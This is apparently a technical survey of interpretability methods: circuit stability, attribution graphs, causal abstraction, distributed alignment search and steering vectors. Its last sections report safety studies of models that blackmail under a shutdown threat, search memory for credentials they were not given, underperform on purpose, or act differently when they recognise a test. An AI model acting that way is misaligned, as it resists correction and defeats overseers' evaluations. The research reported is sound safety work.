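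The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.561 across bootstrap resamples, about the overlap between two 25-edge circuits that share 18 edges. It averaged 0.790 for new datasets from the same generators and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The lower bootstrap average is surprising because a bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples. The bootstrap result may therefore overstate how much circuits would change with new data.

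Part of the variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. The circuit found also depended on the search settings. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination gave a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086.

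On the other two tasks, the results for settings are less worrying than they seem, because none of the circuits worked well. The instruction-tuned model's indirect-object circuits, which had between 3 and 12 edges, disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Low overlap between circuits that fail to reproduce a behaviour is poor evidence about how much successful circuits overlap. On Greater-Than the error was mostly around 20%, so the instability there is more informative.

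Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes CEAP, another edge-scoring method, whose circuits overlap across resamples at least as much as those of EAP-IG. It also reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. Some disagreement between circuits may therefore reflect real differences in how the model handles each kind of prompt, which a single circuit for the whole task would hide.

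### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs avoid averaging over prompts by tracing the computation on a single one. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the current form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate the MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then substitute the transcoders for the MLPs and trace the computation in this replacement model instead of the original network.

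For a given prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values they had in the original model. They also add error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, so that the replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The input to each feature t is then a simple sum,

inputₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature, token or error term, and wₛₜ is the total weight of its direct connections to t. Each term aₛwₛₜ is an edge in the graph. The researchers then remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

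The error terms make the replacement model match the original exactly, but only on that prompt and without interventions. Without the error terms, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts tested. A graph can therefore describe the replacement model correctly while the original network computes the answer in another way. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended to a certain word.

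To check a graph, researchers change the original model's activations along a feature's direction and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state on this prompt. It doesn't confirm untested edges, and strong interventions can create activations unlike those the model normally produces.

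### Benchmarks and baselines

Researchers had tested their circuit-finding methods on different tasks with different metrics, so it was hard to tell which method was best. The circuit track of *MIB* fixes the tasks, models and pairs of prompts. Its tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and its four language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For a circuit C, faithfulness is

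f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, the full model's value, and lower is better.

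A circuit can score well on CPR but poorly on CMD. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, the highest CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 small was 2.43. The average circuit therefore separated the right name from the wrong one more than twice as strongly as the full model does. A method can achieve this by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers. An explanation of the model should include these components, and CMD penalises circuits that omit them.

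The circuit track of the competition received eight methods from three teams. The best CPR score came from averaging the edge scores of four methods. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign across bootstrap samples. Its method reached a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, better than the 0.03 of ordinary edge attribution patching, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 of edge attribution patching.

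Random circuits scored 0.75 for GPT-2 small, so all of the better methods clearly do better than chance. But CMD depends little on circuits small enough for a person to study, because circuits with up to 1% of the edges, about 325 in GPT-2 small, cover only a hundredth of the size range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to that size, and everything from 2% of the edges on, would still score about 0.015.

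A random network provides another baseline. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, much as a standard analysis of brain scans in a 2009 study found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They propose running the same method on a randomised copy of the network and testing whether the trained network gives a stronger result. They demonstrate the formal test only for classifiers trained on activations, and they call passing it a very low bar.

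### Guarantees for adaptive testing

Researchers often check a circuit's score as results come in, stop when it looks good, or search for prompts where the circuit fails. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a fixed number of tests and a single look at the result. Asiaee instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals Cₙ such that

P(θ is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the true average score and δ is the allowed error probability, such as 0.05. The guarantee holds however often the researcher looks and whenever the tests stop.

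A simple construction gives the nth look an error allowance of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), so that the allowances add up to δ. The interval's margin on each side of the average is then √(log(2/δₙ)/(2n)). With δ = 0.05, the margin after 2,000 tests of a score between 0 and 1 is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval computed only once. Asiaee also uses a narrower interval based on betting. For each candidate value of θ, an imaginary gambler bets against that value under rules that would be fair if it were correct. If the gambler's money ever grows by a factor of 1/δ, which is 20 here, the method rejects that value. On the indirect-object task, this reduced the margin to about 0.005.

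To search for failures without biasing the average, the researcher draws some tests from the intended distribution and the rest from one that favours likely failures. The researcher then weights each result by the test's intended probability divided by its actual probability, so a test made twice as likely counts half as much.

Asiaee tested circuits with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads by restoring their clean activations in the corrupted run. With the betting method, between 102 and 118 tests were enough to certify that each circuit recovers at least 90% of the clean behaviour on average. The heads in the three-head circuit are Name Movers, whose clean activations already include what earlier heads computed, so the result doesn't mean that three heads perform the task alone. Miller and colleagues also note that restoring a circuit this way lets the clean signal travel through edges outside it,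 while ablating everything outside the circuit doesn't.

The guarantee covers sampling error in the chosen score. As Asiaee acknowledges, it can't show that the score measures the right thing, or which of five certified circuits is the correct account.

### "A circuit" and "the circuit"

Even exact measurements on every possible input can leave several circuits to choose from. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy.

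They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In larger networks with up to five neurons per hidden layer, the median total rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number but didn't eliminate the ambiguity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

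These numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by one unimportant edge. Accuracy is also a weak criterion. Requiring completeness might exclude many of the 85, because circuits that agree on ordinary inputs can respond differently when they lose the same neuron. But nobody has shown that stricter tests leave only one circuit, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit didn't single one out either.

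A successful faithfulness test supports the claim that there is a set of components sufficient for the behaviour under the chosen ablation. Calling the set "the circuit" implies that it is the only one, apart from differences that don't matter. To support that, researchers have to say which differences don't matter and rule out the alternatives. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction between existence and uniqueness. Researchers need uniqueness if they want to know how the network produces the behaviour, but may not if they only want to predict or control it.

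Joshi and colleagues also examined how often papers use stronger language than their methods support. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and placed both the method and the wording of each claim on Pearl's ladder. For example, activation patching counted as interventional evidence, while the phrase "the circuit" counted as a counterfactual claim. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than the method. For the 16 papers on circuit discovery, the average rate was 64%.

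The audit is suggestive, but its measurements are not very reliable. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original classifications. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and arranged checks of 43 claims against the papers. Seven language models then classified all the claims again. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.66 for the method but 0.56 for the wording, below the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. Their agreement on how confident to be was only 0.11.

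The coding rules also take conventional phrases literally, even though "the circuit" may mean only the one that the paper describes. A caveat later in the paper doesn't lower the score. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified claims whose gap depended only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47%. Their guidance is inconsistent about the word "encodes", which the coding rules treat as counterfactual and the checklist for researchers treats as associational. Across the seven models, the share of claims with overly strong wording ranged from 34% to 66%, so the figure of roughly half depends heavily on which model classifies the claims.

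## Testing what a representation encodes

A circuit lists the components that matter for a behaviour, but not the information they hold. Causal abstraction is the theory behind the earlier test of a high-level model. The test checks whether setting a variable in the high-level model gives the same result as setting its counterpart in the network. Here the high-level model is a simple algorithm for the task.

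A network's weights determine every low-level causal fact about it, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that people can't learn much from reading the weights. Their theory of causal abstraction gives the conditions under which a short algorithm with meaningful variables is a faithful simplification of those facts and not just a plausible one.

In the simplest case, each variable has its own group of neurons and a rule that translates their values into the variable's value. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm could compute B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second does), and then compare them. In their small, hand-built network, the first two hidden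 units are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both units are zero if the first two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The two units together therefore correspond to B₁, which is true when both are zero and false otherwise.

### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and we hypothesize that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. An interchange intervention takes S from one problem, the source, and inserts it into another, the base. Let the base be 1 + 2 + 4 and the source 3 + 5 + 1.

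1. Run the algorithm on the source. S is 3 + 5 = 8.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with S set to 8. The answer is 8 + 4 = 12.
3. Patch the site that supposedly holds S from the network's source run into its base run, and check whether the output is 12.

The third step is ordinary activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts a particular output. Here, that output is not the right answer to either problem. Other hypotheses about the site predict different outputs.

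| What the site holds | Patched calculation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8 + 4 | 12 |
| a | 3 + 2 + 4 | 9 |
| b | 1 + 5 + 4 | 10 |
| c | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 |
| The final answer | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 4 | 7 |

Two of the hypotheses predict 9 for this pair of problems, so researchers use many pairs to distinguish them. Even then, patching a whole site that holds a and b separately would always give the same outputs as patching one that holds their sum. If the site held them separately, the algorithm would still be a correct abstraction of the network, but the network would not yet have done the first addition there. Patching only part of the site could reveal that the values are separate, because swapping a or b alone would give 9 or 10.

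The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[network(bᵢ; site ← sᵢ) = algorithm(bᵢ; S ← sᵢ)],

where 1[·] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. An IIA of 100% means that the algorithm predicted the result of every swap tested. Low scores need a baseline. On a yes/no task, guessing gives 50%, and if the swap shouldn't change the answer, patching a site that the network ignores also counts as a success.

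### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely have particular neurons dedicated to one variable. In a network trained on the task with two pairs, earlier work had found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂. The researchers found a match after rotating a layer's activations, so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions instead of neurons.

A version of the adder with two units shows why rotation helps. Let

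h₁ = S + 2c, h₂ = 2S − c, output = 0.6h₁ + 0.2h₂,

so that the output is S + c. The base activation is (11, 2) and the source activation is (10, 15). Patching h₁ alone gives an output of 6.4, and patching h₂ alone gives 9.6. But if S rises by 1, the activation moves by (1, 2), so S has a direction of its own. Swapping only the part of the activation along that direction gives (16, 12), and the output is 12.

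Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such directions. Let the rows of V be k perpendicular directions of length 1. The patched activation is

h_patched = h_base + VᵀV(h_source − h_base).

This is equivalent to rotating both activations, copying k coordinates from the source to the base, and rotating back. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts V to minimise

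L = −Σ log p(y* | base, h_patched),

where y* is the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that weren't used to train V.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used DAS to trace one variable of the indirect-object task through GPT-2 small. The variable was whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. At the last token, a single direction had an IIA of about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention block, and 69% in the residual stream leaving the layer. The attention heads in layer 8 therefore seem to write much of this information, which agrees with the earlier finding that some of the S-Inhibition heads are in that layer.

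### The subspace illusion

DAS searches for any direction that produces the desired output, so it can find one that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen. In their toy network, the input x reaches the output through one hidden unit, h₃. There are two other units. One, h₁, also copies x, but the output ignores it. The other, h₂, is always zero, but the output would respond to it if it changed:

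h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃.

Take a base with x = 1 and a source with x = 5, and look only at the plane of h₁ and h₂.

| Direction patched | (h₁, h₂) after the patch | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| h₁ only | (5, 0) | 1 |
| h₂ only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (3, 2) | 5 |

The two activations differ by (4, 0). The part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2), so the patch raises h₂ from 0 to 2 and adds 4 to the output, which then matches the source's exactly. The patch does this by using information from h₁, which the network ignores, to change h₂. This second direction is *dormant*, meaning that it affects the output but never varies on real inputs. Changing it creates an off-distribution state and makes the diagonal seem to encode x.

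Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction for name position in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so changes along at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions don't affect its output. They split the learned direction into the part that affects later computation and the part that doesn't, and patched each separately. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream.

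| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | IIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The patch is meant to give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, and a fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means that it does so on average. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the ignored part, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of it. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly raises the logit difference instead of lowering it.

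Patching a direction in a model's activations can change its output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. Patching a single direction is also roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the MLP's weights. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing a fact works even in layers that don't seem to store it.

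### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu and colleagues accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test for illusions also rules out good explanations. Their example is h₃, the unit that really carries x in the toy network. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as an illusion under the test.

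This calculation is flawed because it doesn't rescale the vector to length 1. Patching along a direction requires this rescaling, and Makelov and colleagues do it. With rescaling, the output does reach 5 and h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make their case stronger. But the diagonal direction also passes, so the test can't distinguish between h₃ and the diagonal direction in this network.

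The two-unit adder supports the reply better. Its output depends only on the activation's component along (3, 1), and patching along that direction copies the source's final answer, 9. Patching along the direction for S gives 12, as it should. The direction for S therefore loses more than half of its effect when only its component along (3, 1) is kept, even though the activation moves along the full direction when S changes. Wu and colleagues make the general point that natural activations vary in some directions that don't affect later layers, and that a faithful representation can include those directions.

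They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. An IIA of 4.2% is tiny for a model that gets 91.6% of the prompts right, and they interpret it as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can fall a lot when behaviour hardly changes. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the logit difference falls by about half and the model still prefers the same name.

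Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often send the same signal, so a component matters if intervening on it removes half of the logit difference, even if that alone doesn't reverse the answer. One of Wu and colleagues' own results supports this argument. Head 6 in layer 8 had an IIA of 0% by itself, but it is an S-Inhibition head, and corrupting it lowered the logit difference more than corrupting any other head in the tests described earlier. A low IIA is therefore weak evidence that a site is irrelevant.

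The criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass this test just by making the model return the source's answer, so passing is weak evidence of how the model represents facts.

Both groups find a strong direction for name position in the residual stream, but they disagree about how to describe a direction that works through a normally inactive route. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of this as a discovery about the network's latent structure. They also note that the toy network copies its input in two ways, like x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels for the toy network's directions are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal the faithful direction and gives the other roles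 to two new directions. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

The result of patching the whole MLP activation seems the strongest evidence that GPT-2 doesn't use the MLP direction on ordinary prompts. If the model used that direction to send information about name position, patching the whole activation should have some of the same effect as patching the direction alone, unless another part of the MLP cancels it. Makelov and colleagues can't rule out cancellation, but they think it unlikely that so many MLPs would contain representations that cancel so neatly.

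### Maps that can match almost anything

DAS allows only rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* asks what happens if the researcher replaces the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function φ, which can bend and fold the space of activations. The patch applies φ to both activations, swaps some of the coordinates, and applies φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. The paper proves that some φ then gives a perfect match between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five conditions:

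- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Intuitively, an activation unique to one input contains all the information about that input, so a flexible enough φ can compute any variable from it. And since some activation leads to each output, φ⁻¹ can map every swapped state to an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. The match then comes from φ and may not be evidence of how the network works.

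The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a φ from data, so the researchers tried to learn one. They used reversible neural networks for φ and tested small MLPs on the task with two pairs. With rotations, IIA for B₁ and B₂ fell sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work. With reversible networks, it was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% in an MLP with random weights.

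Later experiments used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. The algorithm had one variable, whether the sentence has the form "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because its last condition fails. The 410-million model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map had an almost perfect IIA at every checkpoint. The IIA for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

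Another experiment used networks trained to use a known algorithm. The task asks whether (P and Q) or (Q and R) is true, where P, Q and R are each a test of whether two vectors are equal. One algorithm computes the two "and" terms and combines them, while another computes Q and (P or R). The researchers trained a network to use the first algorithm in its second layer. With rotations, IIA in this network was essentially perfect for the first algorithm and around 75% for the second. In a network trained to use the second algorithm instead, IIA with rotations was around 65% for the first. With flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect for both algorithms in both networks. This is stronger evidence than the results from random networks because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used, and only rotations distinguished it from the other.

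In practice, even the best of these maps didn't get far above 50% on the task with two pairs for an algorithm that stores the first object and does the rest in one step. With only 1,000 training examples, a map reached 99% on those examples, so it could memorise a match that didn't generalise.

### Restricting the map and testing new inputs

One response is to allow only linear maps such as rotations. The usual argument is that the next layer can easily read information stored along a direction, so a linear map is more likely to find something the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But some smaller recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store each symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction, so that one line can hold several positions.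 A rule that allows only linear maps would miss such cases. Even a rotation may learn part of the task itself, since in the Pythia experiments the IIA of rotations was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, respond by separating implementation from explanation. A network might compute B₁ and then compute the final answer directly from all four objects. It never computes B₂, but one can recover B₂ by comparing B₁ with the answer, so a flexible translation would count the network as using both variables. But to set B₁ while leaving B₂ alone, a researcher would have to rewrite the rule that produces the answer. Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation gives control over the network's outputs. They deny that this makes the algorithm a good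 explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training.

The minimal sense rules out hardly any algorithm. Prediction is a more useful standard, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* includes a test of it. In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. With separate names for training and testing, even a flexible map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, a flexible map still matched the algorithm perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

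Held-out data does not always solve the problem. In the experiments on small MLPs, the test inputs were new random vectors, yet flexible maps still scored over 80% on a random network and nearly 100% for the wrong algorithm. New inputs seem to help only if they differ from the training inputs in a way that the map can't handle on its own. Researchers who use a flexible map therefore also need other controls, such as fitting the same kind of map to a random network and to rival algorithms.

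### The causal-variable track of MIB

The *MIB* benchmark has two tracks, one comparing methods for finding circuits and the other comparing methods for locating variables. In the second track, entrants submit an invertible map for a model's activations and say which of the mapped coordinates hold the variable, and their entries are scored by IIA. Arad and colleagues report the 2025 results, including these averages across layers for Llama-3.1 8B. "Country" is the country of a named city, "carry" is the 1 carried when adding two-digit numbers, and "answer order" is the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question.

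| Method | Country | Carry | Answer order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the whole activation | 47% | 35% | 46% |
| Choose neurons | 53% | 47% | 66% |
| Choose principal components | 48% | 37% | 53% |
| Choose sparse autoencoder features | 50% | 38% | 58% |
| DAS | 58% | 54% | 77% |
| DAS with a simple non-linearity | 70% | 53% | – |
| DAS with an added MLP | 70% | – | 81% |

DAS beat the other standard methods on all three variables. This is expected because DAS learns its directions from the outputs that the score is based on, while sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis find their features without using the task. Choosing single neurons worked better than choosing autoencoder features, even though researchers train autoencoders to find more interpretable units.

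The last two rows come from the only team that entered this track. Its additions raised the country score by 12 points but didn't improve the carry score. The MLP did no better on country than the simpler non-linearity. Arad and colleagues warn that the gains may come from the map learning the variable itself, and they ask for more controls.

Low scores are ambiguous too. For the carry variable in Gemma-2, a model with two billion weights, DAS averaged 31% and swapping the whole activation averaged 29%. The model may not compute a carry as a separate step, or it may do so in a form that neither method can isolate.

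## Adding directions to activations: steering as evidence

Distributed alignment search replaces the part of an activation that lies along a direction with the corresponding part from a source prompt. Steering is cruder because the researcher adds the same vector whatever the prompt, and no algorithm predicts the exact output. But steering works on long, open-ended tasks for which nobody can write a matched prompt, and AI developers now use it in safety assessments.

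### Building and applying a steering vector

The usual recipe takes two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the text describes a test, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h on positive prompts) − mean(h on negative prompts).

In contrastive activation addition, the researcher replaces h with h + αv while the model processes a new prompt, often at every token. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025) explains that another method, representation engineering, uses the first principal component of the differences between paired examples. Researchers also steer with the direction that a sparse autoencoder assigns to a feature.

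The vector v contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the prompts about tests are also more formal, v includes formality. The average can also point in a very different direction from the individual differences. Suppose two pairs of prompts give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine is only 0.32. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the average cosine between the individual differences and v is high and when the two sets of activations separate clearly along v.

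A vector's length also affects how strongly it steers. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), each vector is the average of 80 differences between the activations for a correct and a wrong answer. Vectors from differently structured questions pointed in different directions, even though the labels meant the same thing. Vectors built from larger differences steered more strongly, but giving all the vectors the same length removed much of that gap. When two vectors steer differently at the same α, the difference may therefore be mostly due to their lengths.

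### Control, use and removal

The toy network from the dispute over the subspace illusion shows what steering can and can't establish. It has h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. At x = 1, the output is 1.

| Unit | Does it carry x? | Output after adding 2 to it | Output after removing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | yes | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | no | 5 | 1 |
| h₃ | yes | 3 | 0 |

Adding 2 to h₂ has the largest effect, although h₂ is always zero on real inputs. So if steering with v changes behaviour, later layers respond to v and a researcher can use it to control the network's behaviour. It doesn't follow that the network uses v without steering.

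Projecting v out comes closer to testing that. With u = v/‖v‖, the researcher replaces the activation h with h − (h·u)u, which removes its component along v. In the toy network, this correctly has no effect for h₂ and a large effect for h₃. But this is zero ablation along a single direction, so it has the same weaknesses as other zero ablation.

Steering with a negative α subtracts the same amount from the component along u on every prompt, while projecting out u sets that component to 0. Suppose the component is 3 on a prompt that looks like a test and 0.5 on an ordinary one. Subtracting 2 leaves 1 on the first prompt, so some of the signal remains, and gives −1.5 on the second, which may be off-distribution.

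Adding a direction and suppressing one can give different results. In the post *emotion and authorization steering both move cheat trained 1*, adding either an emotion vector or an authorization vector changed a model's rate of cheating by up to 52 percentage points, but suppressing the directions found by two probes (classifiers trained on activations) didn't reduce it. The post attributes this to the difference between adding and suppressing. There may be a simpler explanation. The post's probes of the prompt state fell to near chance on conditions left out of their training, and suppressing a direction that never tracked cheating would do little.

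A direction that predicts a behaviour can be a poor means of steering it. Gemma 3 12B, an open model, blackmails an executive in about two thirds of runs on one prompt that threatens it with shutdown. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a direction that predicts the model's choice, but standard steering along it works poorly. Steering along a nearby "desperate versus calm" direction raises or lowers the rate of blackmail.

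Even if adding v reliably controls a model's behaviour, that doesn't show that v stands for one concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so the results don't show how often a difference of averages behaves this way.

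Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes a case that nobody designed. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for credentials it lacked. The researchers reran the session while steering the model with an autoencoder feature for "unsafe and risky code". Subtracting the feature and adding it both reduced the searching, but for different reasons. The model did the task by ordinary means when the feature was subtracted, and stopped and refused when it was added. In some other settings, moderate amounts of steering increased the misbehaviour and larger amounts suppressed it.

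Anthropic suggests that the feature encodes both the risky action and disapproval of it. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature support this, since all are negative and intense, such as "hateful" and "disgusted". But even the closest has a cosine similarity of just 0.13 with the feature, so it accounts for only 1.7% of the feature's squared length. The refusals are better evidence for the explanation than this resemblance.

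### Suppressing evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Safety researchers therefore steer against the model's representation of the situation as a test, to try to find out what it would do without that representation.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tests steering on a model whose behaviour in deployment is already known. The researchers trained the model to recognise evaluations and to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program handles) to its Python code only during them. Adding a steering vector made it act as if deployed. This shows that the method can work, although a behaviour trained into a model for an experiment may be easier to suppress than one that arises without deliberate training.

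Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes applying the method to that model, and Anthropic then applied it to an early version of Mythos Preview. In both cases the researchers built vectors from contrasting prompts and subtracted them at every layer. They used a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the most they could apply before outputs began to degenerate. Since the residual stream carries each change forward, the changes at successive layers can add up.

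For comparison, they also steered with vectors labeled "random" in the cards, which came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one in which a train arrives at a station and one in which it leaves. They then ran automated audits, in which one model tests the target in many simulated scenarios and a grader scores its behavior.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) |
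| --- | --- | --- |
| Vectors suppressed | two for evaluation versus deployment; testing versus conversation; fiction versus reality | test awareness; sensitivity to monitoring; behaving differently when observed |
| Effect on misbehaviour | moderate rise for testing versus conversation, much smaller for the rest | moderate rise for all three |
| Rate compared with other models, unsteered | above Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, below Sonnet 4.5 | below Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
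| Largest change | cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts | cooperation with misuse |

In Opus 4.6, rates of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero under every vector. Scores on two biology tasks didn't change, so the researchers found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming. In Mythos Preview, no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

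Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the rise in Opus 4.6. The model may cooperate with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest. Or checking for a test may be part of how it recognises a suspicious request, in which case that safeguard would also work in deployment. Steering can't show which explanation is right, because subtracting the vector would weaken the safeguard in either case.

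The steered Opus 4.6 may also have avoided blackmail while still recognising the test, which makes its near-zero blackmail rate less reassuring. It almost stopped mentioning that it might be in a test, but the researchers also looked for unspoken awareness using an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. Steering substantially reduced the signs of this awareness, but they remained fairly common.

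That check probably overstates how much awareness remained. It sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the oracle mentioned an evaluation on any of them. If the oracle wrongly mentioned one on 2% of tokens, with independent errors, it would flag 64% of transcripts with no awareness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) did find unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6 using another tool that puts activations into words, and corroborated its case studies with independent methods.

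More recent assessments rely heavily on reading activations. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts link awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43% of transcripts, and Opus 5.5 on 36%.

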